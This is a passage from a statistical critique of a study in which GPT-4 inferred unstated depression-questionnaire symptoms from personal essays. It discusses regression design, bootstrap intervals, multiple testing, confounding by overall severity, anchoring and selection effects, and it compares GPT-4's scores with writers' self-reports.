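*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) introduces the method with a student who timed the advertisements in ten half-hours of basic cable television. The average was 9.21 minutes. Hesterberg drew 10,000 resamples of ten values each, and the middle 95% of their averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes. This range is a percentile interval, which Hesterberg calls "quick-and-dirty" because it is too short in samples this small. A correction widens it by using more extreme percentiles. For an average of 34 values, a 90% interval would run from about the 4.3rd to the 95.7th percentile instead of from the 5th to the 95th.

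That correction is for an average, and a regression on 34 essays has further problems. A resample of 34 contains only about 22 different essays. If just two essays in the mood equation mention appetite, roughly 13% of resamples will contain neither. The software will then skip the coefficient, return an arbitrary number or stop. The analyst should record how often this happens, because an interval that leaves out those resamples describes only the ones where the fit worked.

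Five hundred resamples are also rather few. Each end of a 90% interval depends on the 25 most extreme values, and by chance 3% or 7% of the full bootstrap distribution could lie beyond it instead of 5%. Hesterberg uses 10,000 by default. Fitting these equations takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use fewer.

A larger problem is the number of coefficients. If all 72 were zero and the intervals were accurate, about seven intervals would still exclude zero on average, because each has a 10% chance of doing so. This average holds even though the tests are not independent. Some of the coefficients are probably not zero, since GPT-4 was prompted to take the stated scores into account, so the number of false findings is probably below seven. But readers can't tell from the published figure which findings are false. Ganesan and colleagues corrected for multiple testing when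 they analysed the wording of the essays, but they report no such correction for the regression.

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each coefficient would then need a 99.86% interval. With 500 resamples, only about a third of one resample would fall beyond each end of that interval, so this correction needs at least 10,000 resamples. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the expected share of false findings among the coefficients that pass.

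An analyst can also estimate the number of chance findings directly by shuffling the inferred appetite scores among the essays and rerunning the whole procedure for all nine equations several hundred times. Shuffling breaks any link between the inferred and stated scores but leaves the fill values and rare mentions unchanged, so any coefficients that survive do so by chance. If an average of 12 survive per run instead of the expected seven, the intervals are too short.

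A coefficient left out of the figure is not necessarily zero. The link from movement to sleep, for example, might be fairly strong but have an interval that includes zero because so few essays mention movement. Publishing all 72 estimates with their intervals and the number of essays that state each predictor would let readers distinguish coefficients that are precisely estimated to be near zero from those with too little data.

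### What the published description leaves open

The printed equation has no intercept (constant term), though this may only be a shortcut in the notation. Ganesan and colleagues worked in Python, where the standard linear regression in the scikit-learn library adds an intercept by default and the basic one in statsmodels does not.

Leaving out the intercept would matter more than usual here. In the worked example, with the gaps filled with 2, omitting it changes the coefficients from 0.50 to 0.33 for mood and from 0.25 to 0.14 for sleep. If we then add a column for movement, which none of the writers mentions, and fill it with 0.5 throughout, this constant column acts as an intercept. Mood and sleep return to 0.50 and 0.25, and movement gets a coefficient of −1.0.

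In the depression study, 97% of the entries in the movement column are the fill value, so the column is nearly constant. If the software used raw scores without an intercept, the movement coefficients would partly reflect the average level of each target, and their intervals could easily exclude zero. One of the strong links in the published results is from stated movement to inferred fatigue, so anyone relying on it should check in the code whether the regression was fitted this way.

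The scale of the coefficients is unclear too. A coefficient of 0.25 means a quarter of a point for each point if the scores are raw, or a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation if they are standardised. Mean filling makes standardised coefficients harder to interpret because it shrinks the spread of a column. With 89% of the sleep column filled, its standard deviation is about a third of that of the stated scores. If the stated sleep scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, a raw coefficient of 0.25 in the appetite equation would become about 0.12 after standardising. The same raw coefficient would become even smaller for a rarer symptom.

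The paper describes the predictors inconsistently. In the equation and the methods section, the only predictors are stated scores, but the results section says that the model was "controlling for all other implicit symptoms". This mismatch was already in the first version of the paper.

Taken literally, the results section describes an equation that also includes the inferred scores for the other symptoms, which would change what the coefficients mean. Suppose a stated sleep problem raises GPT-4's estimates for both fatigue and appetite. An equation for appetite that holds inferred fatigue fixed compares essays with different sleep scores but the same fatigue estimate, which removes some of the effect of sleep it was meant to measure. Including the inferred scores would also bring the number of predictors to 16, too many for the 34 essays in the mood equation.

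The wording of the results may have a simpler explanation. Filling the cells of unstated symptoms with a mean holds them constant in the sense that every such cell contains the same number. But this is not statistical control, and it doesn't separate the effect of stated sleep from the effect of whatever GPT-4 inferred about fatigue. Ganesan and colleagues say they will release their code, which would settle these points.

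### Scores that run from 0 to 3

Linear regression treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and it can predict impossible scores. In the worked example, the two-column version predicts an appetite score of −0.5 for a writer who has a mood score of 0 and doesn't mention sleep.

An ordinal model avoids both problems. The most common kind, the proportional-odds model, predicts the odds of scoring at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. Each threshold has its own constant, but all three share the same coefficients. The model therefore assumes that poor sleep multiplies the odds of scoring above "none" by the same factor as the odds of scoring "severe".

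The assumption can fail. *Analyzing Gensini Score as a Semi-Continuous Outcome* tests it on a score for the severity of coronary artery disease, with a blood-clotting mutation called Factor V Leiden as the predictor. The mutation was not significantly linked to whether a patient had the disease, but the link tended to grow stronger at higher levels of severity. Estimating the link separately for each level solved the statistical problem, but the results were hard to interpret.

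GPT-4 used so little of the scale that a simpler model may be enough. It gave concentration a 0 in 36% of essays, a 1 in 58%, a 2 in 6% and never a 3. For movement, almost 99% of scores were 0 or 1. The analyst can therefore use logistic regression to predict whether the score is above 0, and lose very little information. Linear coefficients are still easier to read because they are in points on the questionnaire. Fitting both models takes little work, and if a coefficient is clearly positive in one and near zero in the other, the analyst should look at the raw scores before trusting either result.

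The regression for suicidal thoughts needs more care because the score rarely varies. GPT-4 scored this symptom 0 in 88% of all essays, or about 839. Only 53 essays state the symptom, so between 786 and 839 of the 902 inferred scores must be 0. A linear coefficient for this target would therefore be small almost regardless of how GPT-4 makes its estimates.

*Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data* (Farewell, Long and colleagues, 2017) reviews models for outcomes of this type. In a two-part model, one part here predicts whether the score is above 0, and the other predicts how high it is when it is above 0. *Analyzing Gensini Score as a Semi-Continuous Outcome* also recommends this approach over the ordinal model.

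For suicidal thoughts, the yes/no part would have between 63 and 116 essays with a score above 0, which is enough for a few predictors. The severity part would have little variation to model, since most of the scores above 0 are 1s. If every essay that mentions appetite has an inferred suicidality score of 0, the logistic coefficient for appetite goes to minus infinity, and the analyst needs a penalty like the one described next to keep it finite.

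### Correlated predictors

Stated scores tend to rise together, which makes their separate coefficients harder to estimate. Across the essays, GPT-4's scores for different symptoms correlate at between 0.23 and 0.78. If two predictors in an equation correlate at 0.78, the standard error of each coefficient is 1.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Changing a few essays can then lower the coefficient for mood and raise the one for loss of interest, while their sum hardly changes. Reporting the sum as well, with its own interval, shows whether this has happened. Mean filling hides some of the correlation, because two filled columns can vary together only in essays that state both symptoms.

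Ridge regression makes the coefficient estimates steadier by minimising the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger λ pulls the coefficients more strongly towards zero. When the gaps in the worked example are filled with 2, a λ of 1 reduces the sleep coefficient from 0.25 to 0.20 and the mood coefficient from 0.50 to 0.33. The mood coefficient shrinks by a third and the sleep coefficient by only a fifth because the mood column varies less.

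Once missing values are filled in, the column for a rarely stated symptom varies little, so ridge regression shrinks its coefficient heavily. This is reasonable when there are few data to support a large coefficient, but it can also make rare symptoms look unimportant. Standardising the columns first removes this difference, so ridge shrinks a coefficient based on 32 essays no more than one based on 500. Because the choice affects how important rare symptoms look, a paper should state whether the columns were standardised.

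Ridge regression is better suited to prediction than to hypothesis testing. Its penalty shrinks coefficients toward zero, and bootstrapping measures how much the coefficients vary but not the bias from this shrinkage. A rule that drops coefficients whose bootstrap interval includes zero therefore no longer has its nominal 10% error rate.

### Prediction on held-out essays

An equation generally fits the essays used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. If all eight predictors were pure noise, a least-squares fit with an intercept would still explain 24% of the variance on average with 34 essays, but just under 1% with the 907 essays in the appetite equation.

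Cross-validation gives a fairer result. The analyst divides the essays into, for example, ten groups, fits the equation on nine, predicts the inferred scores in the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The fill values must come from the nine fitted groups each time. The natural benchmark is to predict the average inferred score for everyone. If the equation does not predict better than that, its coefficients are not worth interpreting. Ganesan and colleagues do not describe such a test in their account of the regression.

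Researchers can also compare versions of the equation by how well each predicts held-out data. If eight stated scores predict inferred appetite no better than stated mood alone, the other seven scores add little to the prediction. If the mention columns improve the prediction and the severity columns do not, GPT-4's estimates depend more on which topics the writer mentions than on how bad the writer says they are. An equation that predicts better can still have an incorrect coefficient, as the fill value of 1 showed.

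In the depression study, each person wrote one essay, so the essays can be split into groups at random. A set of clinical notes often includes several about the same patient. All of a patient's notes should go in the same group, and the bootstrap should resample patients instead of notes. Otherwise the equation is tested on patients whose other notes were used to fit it, and 20 notes about one patient with insomnia are counted as if they were about 20 different patients.

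## Reading the results of the depression study

These are the main coefficients that Ganesan and colleagues report for GPT-4:

| Inferred score | Stated predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | Loss of interest | .60 |
| Loss of interest | Depressed mood | .49 |
| Loss of interest | Difficulty concentrating | .24 |
| Sleep problems | Depressed mood | .26 |
| Appetite change | Sleep problems | .24 |
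| Fatigue | Sleep problems | .18 |
| Suicidal thoughts | Depressed mood, loss of interest | .10 to .17 |

If the coefficients are in raw points, inferred loss of interest rises by about 1.5 points when stated mood goes from 0 to 3, and inferred fatigue rises by about 0.5 points when stated sleep changes by the same amount.

The first two rows concern the same pair of symptoms, and the smaller number is more reliable. The .60 comes from the mood equation, which uses only 34 essays, while the .49 comes from 442 essays, at least 408 of which state mood. The .24 for concentration is based on less evidence, because probably only about 40 of those 442 essays mention concentration. One of them is the printed example with the mislabelled concentration score.

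Ganesan and colleagues call the effects on suicidal thoughts small, but they look small partly because these scores vary little. Across all the essays, GPT-4's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.92 for mood, 0.64 for sleep and 0.50 for suicidal thoughts. A rise of one standard deviation in stated mood therefore goes with a rise of about 0.37 standard deviations in inferred sleep. For suicidal thoughts, the same calculation gives between 0.16 and 0.31, depending on the predictor and coefficient. These effects are still weaker than the one on sleep, but by much less than the raw coefficients of .26 and .10 suggest.

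Nearly every stated symptom predicts inferred fatigue, but stated fatigue predicts little. Worthlessness or guilt is linked only to depressed mood. Ganesan and colleagues present these patterns as "novel hypotheses of symptom mechanisms" and describe sleep and fatigue as "broadly influenced" by other symptoms.

### One-way links

Stated sleep predicts inferred fatigue, but the published figure has no link from fatigue to sleep. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 treats poor sleep as a cause of fatigue. However, unequal coefficients can arise without any direction of influence, as in these invented counts for 100 people:

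| | Tired | Not tired |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 18 | 2 |
| Sleeps well | 42 | 38 |

Of the people who sleep badly, 90% are tired, compared with 52.5% of those who sleep well. The coefficient for predicting tiredness from bad sleep is the difference, 0.375. In the other direction, 30% of tired people sleep badly, compared with 5% of those who are not tired, so the coefficient is 0.25. The first coefficient is 50% larger only because tiredness is split more evenly than bad sleep in this group and so varies more.

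*A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) gives the general rule. If an analyst regresses each symptom on all the others in one data set, the two slopes between any pair of symptoms are proportional to the same partial correlation, which is the pair's correlation after controlling for the other symptoms. The two slopes also have the same t-statistic, so under the standard test either both are significant or neither is.

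The depression study can find a link in one direction but not the other because it estimates the two directions from essays by different writers. Measuring how GPT-4 adjusts its fatigue estimate for the severity of a sleep problem requires essays that mention sleep but not fatigue, while measuring the reverse requires essays that mention fatigue but not sleep.

GPT-4's fatigue scores also vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.70 over all essays, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for appetite, concentration, movement and suicidal thoughts. This gives an equation for fatigue more variation to account for, which may be part of why so many symptoms predict it. Stated fatigue scores may instead vary too little. People who mention tiredness are usually tired, so these scores may be mostly 1s and 2s, and a narrow range makes a coefficient less precise. A shortage of essays is not the explanation, since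 240 state fatigue and only 108 state sleep.

The absence of a link from the figure is also weak evidence that the two coefficients differ. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, warned against treating a significant effect in one analysis and a non-significant effect in another as evidence that the effects differ. Suppose the coefficient from sleep to fatigue is .18, with a 90% interval from .04 to .32, and the one from fatigue to sleep is .10, with an interval from −.02 to .22. The figure would show only the first. But the difference is .08, and if the estimates are independent, its 90% interval runs from about −.10 to .26, which includes zero.

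The analyst can easily add a direct test of whether the two coefficients differ. For each bootstrap resample, the analyst fits both equations and subtracts one coefficient from the other, then forms an interval from the 500 or more differences. An interval that excludes zero would show that the fitted coefficients differ, though the different writers and spreads could still be the reason. It would not show that GPT-4 has a causal belief about sleep and fatigue, let alone that one causes the other in people.

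### Agreement with the writers' own answers

The coefficients describe how the inferred scores vary, but they don't measure the scores' accuracy. Averaged over the nine symptoms, GPT-4's stated scores correlate with the writers' PHQ-9 answers at .57 (about 32% shared variance) and its inferred scores at .39 (about 15%). Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a text that doesn't mention appetite gives any reader less evidence about the writer's appetite.

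For suicidal thoughts, the correlation falls from .75 when GPT-4 marked them as stated to .21 when it inferred them. According to the score distributions, about 379 of the 955 writers reported at least some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, but GPT-4 gave only about 116 writers a score above 0. So at least 263 people who reported such thoughts received a 0. Since 60% of all the writers answered 0, that may often be the most likely answer for someone who does not raise the subject. But a score of 0 would also do the most harm in a screening tool if a clinician took it to mean that there was no risk.

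A correlation can't reveal whether the scores are too high or too low. These averages, calculated from the published distributions, show that most of GPT-4's were much too low:

| Symptom | Average, self-report | Average, GPT-4 | Above 0, self-report | Above 0, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 1.43 | 1.32 | 76% | 75% |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | 1.38 | 1.02 | 76% | 72% |
| Fatigue | 1.76 | 0.91 | 85% | 71% |
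| Worthlessness or guilt | 1.38 | 0.77 | 71% | 57% |
| Sleep problems | 1.56 | 0.76 | 75% | 65% |
| Difficulty concentrating | 1.30 | 0.70 | 72% | 64% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.66 | 0.17 | 40% | 12% |
| Appetite change | 1.37 | 0.46 | 69% | 43% |
| Slowed or restless movement | 0.72 | 0.48 | 45% | 47% |
| Total | 11.6 | 6.6 | | |

The average writer scored above the usual screening threshold of 10 on their own answers but well below it on GPT-4's. GPT-4 underestimated depressed mood, which nearly every essay stated, by only 0.11 points. It underestimated fatigue and problems with sleep and appetite, which it mostly inferred, by 0.80 to 0.92 points. GPT-4 also rarely gave the top score of 3. For fatigue, 35% of writers gave themselves a 3, while GPT-4 gave a 3 in 0.4% of essays. Ganesan and colleagues describe its rate of 0s as "very similar" to self-report, which is true for mood but not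 for appetite or suicidal thoughts.

Lin compares two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In their typical configurations, they were almost equally good at ranking people who screened positive above people who didn't, but they flagged very different numbers of people. For every 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive by self-report, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Resetting the cut-offs with questionnaires from 40 local participants raised average accuracy from 61% to 75%. Even after this correction, two models would still disagree about roughly one person in five.

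### Specific symptoms or general distress

An inferred appetite score can correlate with self-reported appetite even if it contains no information about appetite. People with severe depression tend to report more of every symptom, so an estimate of overall severity will correlate with all nine answers. The essay question makes overall severity easy to judge because it asked people to make the "strength and the number" of the aspects they described reflect their overall state, and to write more about being depressed if they were depressed.

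The test is whether inferred appetite correlates more strongly with self-reported appetite than with self-reported fatigue, sleep or guilt. The averages of .57 and .39 don't show this because they only compare inferred and self-reported scores for the same symptom. Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, ran similar tests on interviews with 275 people, scoring what they said by how closely it matched the items of two questionnaires. The scores reflected general distress more than specific symptoms. A small symptom-specific effect appeared in only one of the two sets of interviews, and only with some scoring methods.

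The wording of the essay question also limits how far the agreement generalizes to other texts. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) compares structured interviews about depression with interviews about a person's life history. "Criterion contamination" means that the text being scored overlaps with the measure used to check the score. An essay that answers "have you been depressed or not?" has this overlap, at least for mood. A cardiology note or a diary entry would have less of it, so correlations for such texts may be lower than in the depression study.

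### Agreement with experts

GPT-4's total scores correlated at .70 to .81 with the questionnaire and the experts' judgments. The experts are a useful comparison because, like GPT-4, they had only the essay. But this also means that their agreement with GPT-4 can't establish that an inferred score is right. If an essay contains no hint of suicidal thoughts, two psychologists and GPT-4 may all give a 0 to someone who reported having them. Ganesan and colleagues did find that GPT-4 agreed better with the experts than with self-report on this symptom. It agreed relatively poorly with both on movement.

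Experts also make errors. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated psychiatric interviews, using an expert panel's ratings of 100 items as the reference. The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached an accuracy of 0.72, better than about 64% of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to see symptoms that the panel did not, while the models more often answered "not assessable". GPT-4 did not have that option in the depression study, so its scores don't show which symptoms it might have declined to estimate.

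The comparison between the clinicians and the models was not quite even. The clinicians watched recordings, in which slowed movement is much easier to notice than in the transcripts the models read.

### Correlations between symptoms

Ganesan and colleagues also correlated GPT-4's nine symptom scores with each other and compared these correlations with those in self-report. The first seven PHQ-9 symptoms had broadly similar patterns in both. GPT-4's scores for suicidal thoughts correlated too weakly with the other symptoms, and its scores for movement correlated too strongly.

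The correlations for suicidal thoughts are weak, as expected from a score that seldom changes. By contrast, GPT-4 scored movement above 0 about as often as the writers did, but it inferred 97% of those scores, apparently from signs of general distress. In the printed example, it gave movement a 1 because avoiding people "may suggest a withdrawal that could be associated with psychomotor retardation". The PHQ-9 asks about movement or speech so slow that others could notice, or unusual restlessness, and someone can avoid people without either. If GPT-4 often reasons this way, movement will be more strongly correlated with the other symptoms in its scores than it is in people.

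The good match on the other seven symptoms doesn't show that GPT-4 scored individual writers correctly. Shuffling its sets of nine scores among the 955 writers would leave every correlation between symptoms unchanged, even though nearly everyone would have another person's scores. *COMPASS 2.0* reports this check. The match between the model's symptom correlations and those in self-report held after the shuffle, but the correlation between the model's PHQ-8 score and the person's own total did not.

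Part of the match may come from the questionnaire's wording. In the first set of interviews in *COMPASS 2.0*, the pattern of language-based symptom correlations correlated at .42 with the pattern in self-report. This fell to .03 after an adjustment for how similarly the items were worded. That figure comes from a small model that compares the meanings of sentences, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in GPT-4. Repeating the adjustment with GPT-4's nine scores would take little work.

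### GPT-5 and newer models

GPT-5's inferred scores agreed less with self-report than GPT-4's did, with an average correlation of .30 compared with .39. For suicidal thoughts, the correlation fell from .21 to .05, which is practically no relationship. Ganesan and colleagues write that shifts in the relationships between symptoms make the lower agreement "interpretable".

The evidence for this is weaker for GPT-5 than for GPT-4. The supplement gives GPT-5's symptom correlations and item ranks, but no regression coefficients. The correlations mix stated and inferred scores, so a change in them could come from how GPT-5 reads what people wrote or from how it estimates what they left out. The ranks come from a Rasch model, which places the symptoms on a common scale of severity. In a complete data set like this one, the order depends only on how many people have each symptom, so it doesn't show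 how one symptom affects the estimate of another.

Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, which is that the two models inferred scores for different essays. GPT-5 marked suicidal thoughts as stated in about 124 essays and GPT-4 in 53. If the extra essays contained hints such as "I don't see the point any more", GPT-4 could use those hints to infer a score. GPT-5 would have marked the symptom as stated in those essays and inferred scores only for essays without such hints. Its correlation for inferred scores could then fall even if it interpreted every essay better. Comparing the models only on essays where neither marked the symptom as stated would remove this difference.

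No one appears to have published a rerun of the regression on a 2026 model. The closest work, Lin's comparison of 11 open models with at most 21 billion parameters each, doesn't separate stated symptoms from inferred ones. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, cite the finding that GPT-4 underemphasizes suicidal thoughts and overemphasizes movement, but they study the internal states of a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They present the finding as a fact about GPT-4's "internal schema", although Ganesan and colleagues derived it entirely from outputs. Someone choosing a model today can't assume that it shares GPT-4's coefficients or its errors.

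### The missing benchmark

The depression study doesn't show whether a coefficient of .24 from sleep to appetite is too high, too low or about right, because it doesn't report how strongly the writers' actual appetite problems vary with the sleep problems they mention. An analyst can find out from the existing data by keeping the same essays, predictors and fill values, replacing GPT-4's inferred appetite scores with the writers' own answers, and running the regression again. The new coefficients would show what a well-informed reader should infer, on average, from the same stated symptoms.

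The eight invented essays from the earlier worked example illustrate this. Sleep scores in brackets are fill values, and the self-reports are also invented.

| Essay | Stated mood | Stated sleep | GPT-4's appetite score | Self-reported appetite | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 1 | (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
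| F | 1 | (2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| G | 2 | (2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| H | 2 | (2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The two fitted equations are:

GPT-4's appetite score ≈ −0.5 + 0.5 × mood + 0.25 × sleep

self-reported appetite ≈ −0.75 + 0.5 × mood + 0.75 × sleep

GPT-4 gives mood the right weight here but gives sleep only a third of the weight it should have. A regression on the error column gives the differences between the two equations' coefficients in one step, 0 for mood and −0.5 for sleep. This always works with least squares when the regressions use the same rows and predictors. The error regression is also the better one to bootstrap, because its intervals show directly whether GPT-4's weights differ from the benchmark's.

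In the real data, the benchmark coefficients may all be larger than GPT-4's because the writers used the whole scale and GPT-4 did not. Self-reported appetite has a standard deviation of about 1.15, roughly twice that of GPT-4's appetite scores. If every benchmark coefficient were about double GPT-4's, the likely problem would be that GPT-4 rarely gives high scores, and a simple rescaling would correct much of it. If only the coefficient for sleep were much larger, GPT-4 would be giving too little weight to sleep. Random error in people's answers would make the benchmark coefficients less precise but would not bias them.

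The benchmark would also help interpret the average correlation of .39. An analyst could use the stated scores to predict self-reported appetite in held-out essays, then correlate those predictions with the real answers. If this correlation were higher than GPT-4's for appetite, a weighted sum of a few scores would have predicted appetite better than GPT-4 did with the whole essay.

Using the experts' scores as the outcome would instead test whether GPT-4 weighs the stated symptoms as the two psychologists do. The psychologists scored only 209 essays, and perhaps seven of those leave mood unstated, too few to fit the mood equation. Their instructions, like GPT-4's, also tied the estimates to the stated scores.

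Published studies of symptoms in other groups are a poor substitute for data from the people who wrote the essays, because the links between PHQ-9 symptoms vary from group to group. In *Prevalence of depression and its association with quality of life*, a study of patients with pacemakers, the strongest link was between loss of interest and low mood (.435), followed by sleep and energy (.390). In *Psychometric network analysis of depression in hypertensive older adults*, which covered 562 people, the strongest link was between sleep and loss of interest (.40). These are partial correlations, so their sizes can't be compared with the regression coefficients. GPT-4's strong link between mood and loss of interest looks natural given the first study, but the second suggests paying more attention to sleep.

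## Finding other explanations for a coefficient

A benchmark based on the writers' own answers can show whether a coefficient is the right size, but not what produced it. GPT-4 reads the whole essay before giving any score, so the text can influence both the stated and inferred scores.

A short calculation gives the size of the resulting bias. Let T be the overall severity that the text conveys to the model, and let S be a stated score. Suppose the model forms an inferred score like this:

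inferred score = γ × T + δ × S + random variation

Here γ is the effect of the text as a whole, and δ is the effect of the stated symptom, which is the part that counts as integration. The analyst cannot observe T and regresses the inferred score on S alone. The slope of that regression is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of S:

slope = δ + γ × Cov(T, S) / Var(S)

The second term is the bias, which is zero only if the general severity of the text has no effect on the inferred score or is unrelated to the stated score.

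Suppose T has a variance of 1, and S is T plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Then Cov(T, S) is 1 and Var(S) is 1.25. If γ is 0.6 and δ is 0, meaning the model never used the stated score, the slope is still 0.6 × 1/1.25 = 0.48. That is about as large as the .49 that Ganesan and colleagues report from stated mood to inferred loss of interest. More essays would not help, because the bootstrap interval would narrow around 0.48.

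Adding other stated scores to the regression spreads the bias among them. Suppose stated mood is T plus noise of variance 0.25, and stated sleep is T plus noise of variance 1. Even if the model uses neither score, the regression gives coefficients of 0.40 for mood and 0.10 for sleep, because mood tracks the severity of the text more closely. Ganesan and colleagues interpret the strong influence of depressed mood and loss of interest as a sign that these are "foundational indicators" in GPT-4's schema. The same pattern would appear if stated mood were the best summary of an essay about being depressed.

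The printed example from the depression study suggests that GPT-4 based its Step 2 estimates on the text, though a model's stated reasons may not show how it reached them. None of its six reasons in Step 2 refers to a score or names a symptom from Step 1. They cite cues such as the overall tone, the writer's avoidance of people and, for fatigue, feeling overwhelmed. The fatigue reason is ambiguous because GPT-4 had already quoted "I feel overwhelmed" as evidence of depressed mood. It may therefore have estimated fatigue from words that express a stated symptom.

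### One impression behind every score

If one overall impression raises or lowers every score, each coefficient is roughly the product of how strongly the target follows the impression and how closely the predictor tracks it. The ratio of the sleep coefficient to the mood coefficient should then be about the same in every equation. Integration would make this ratio vary between equations, because poor sleep is more relevant to fatigue than to guilt.

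An analyst can check this with the 72 fitted coefficients, although the ratios will be imprecise for rare symptoms and each equation uses different essays. The ratios may be uneven, because in the published links, stated sleep problems predict inferred fatigue and appetite problems but not inferred guilt. However, the absence of a link is weak evidence.

Another check is to score each symptom in a separate call. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured the halo effect as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. Scoring the five essay-marking criteria in separate calls roughly halved the median halo across six cheaper models, from .31 to .16. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, found that the effect of judging all criteria in one pass varied between models. If separate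 calls shrink a coefficient, a shared impression or earlier scores in the same reply probably contributed to it. If the coefficient stays the same, the model may still be forming the same impression each time it reads the text.

### The instruction in Step 2

A coefficient may also reflect the prompt's instruction to factor in the symptoms already identified. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model given a vague prompt may respond to features the researcher did not intend, but an overly specific prompt may measure only how well the model follows instructions.

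Following the instruction is still a kind of integration, since the estimate changes with the stated symptoms. But it is poor evidence of what GPT-4 would do if a clinician asked only for nine scores. The instruction treats all identified symptoms alike, so following it should produce fairly similar coefficients for relevant and irrelevant symptoms.

To check whether a coefficient depends on the instruction, researchers can rerun the essays with a version of Step 2 that asks only for estimated scores, keeping the original labels and stated scores. If the coefficient does depend on the instruction, it should shrink.

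### Similar wording in the questionnaire

The prompt describes loss of interest as "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" and fatigue as "Feeling tired or having little energy", so both descriptions contain the word "little". The descriptions of sleep and concentration problems both begin with "Trouble". If GPT-4 responds to such overlaps, similarly worded items will have larger coefficients than the connection between the symptoms justifies.

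An analyst can use a language model to measure how similar the descriptions in each of the 36 pairs are, then check whether more similar pairs have larger coefficients, much as *COMPASS 2.0* did for symptom correlations. But related symptoms often have to be described in related words, so adjusting for wording can also remove a real link between them.

Rewording the items is a better test. The analyst could describe fatigue as "Running out of energy early in the day" and rerun the model on the same essays. If the coefficient from loss of interest to fatigue falls sharply, the original wording probably inflated it. Several rewordings are better than one, because each one also changes the meaning slightly.

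### Earlier answers in the same reply

A model's later scores can shift towards those it has already written, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries on four qualities in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human scores. Part of this difference could come from a general impression of each summary rather than anchoring. The researchers also changed the position of coherence in the list. GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence was .400 when that quality came first and .368 when it came last.

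Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used random scores to separate anchoring from the influence of the text. Eight models rated the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier score. That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. Seven models gave lower ratings with the note, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Leaving GPT-4's stated scores out of the prompt may therefore work better than telling it to ignore them.

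Kapetanovic and colleagues examined selected models' probabilities for different ratings and found that the presence of the note mattered much more than the number in it. A regression coefficient for severity depends on the number, so if stated scores work like these notes, anchoring would mainly affect the coefficients for whether an essay mentions a symptom. The comparison is loose, though, because the notes rated the same quality as the new score, while a stated sleep score comes before an estimate for a different symptom.

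Anchoring should also depend on the order of the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the criteria in a prompt could shift one model's average score for a criterion by up to 0.80 on a five-point scale. If the analyst randomizes the order for each essay, they can test whether the coefficient from sleep to appetite is larger when the two scores are close together in the reply.

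*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested whether models score a business proposal differently when ten criteria share one prompt than when each has its own. Many of the scores differed, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The paper recommends separate prompts when the criteria should be independent.

### Which essays enter the equation

The essay question asked people to write about the aspects "most important and meaningful to you". The appetite equation includes only people who did not mention appetite in their essays, and this selection can create a correlation between unrelated symptoms.

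Suppose sleep and appetite problems are independent, and each is equally likely to have a severity of 1, 2 or 3. Each writer mentions the worse problem, or both if they are equally bad. There are then three equally common kinds of writer who mention only sleep:

| Sleep problem (mentioned) | Appetite problem (not mentioned) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |

The average appetite problem is 1 when sleep is 2, and 1.5 when sleep is 3. A regression on these writers' actual symptoms would therefore give sleep a coefficient of 0.5, although the two problems are unrelated in the full group. The benchmark regression on self-reports would have this bias, and GPT-4's coefficients could too if GPT-4 has learned what people tend to leave out. Ganesan and colleagues describe the coefficients as learned patterns of "symptom co-occurrence", but this pattern would reflect what people choose to write.

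Selection can also hide a link. If people mention mild sleep problems only when they are listing everything that is wrong, essays with low stated sleep scores will be unusually bleak. The bleak tone would raise the appetite estimates for those essays and make the sleep coefficient smaller.

To check for selection, the analyst can delete the target symptom from essays that mention it, have GPT-4 estimate it from the rest, and add these essays to the equation. The quotations from Step 1 show which words to delete. Loss of interest is the best symptom to try, since GPT-4 marked it as stated in just over half of the essays. If the coefficients change substantially, they depend on which writers happened to mention loss of interest. The analyst can also compare the new estimates with the deleted words. Some traces of the symptom will remain, so a person should read a sample of the edited essays.

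### Silence as evidence

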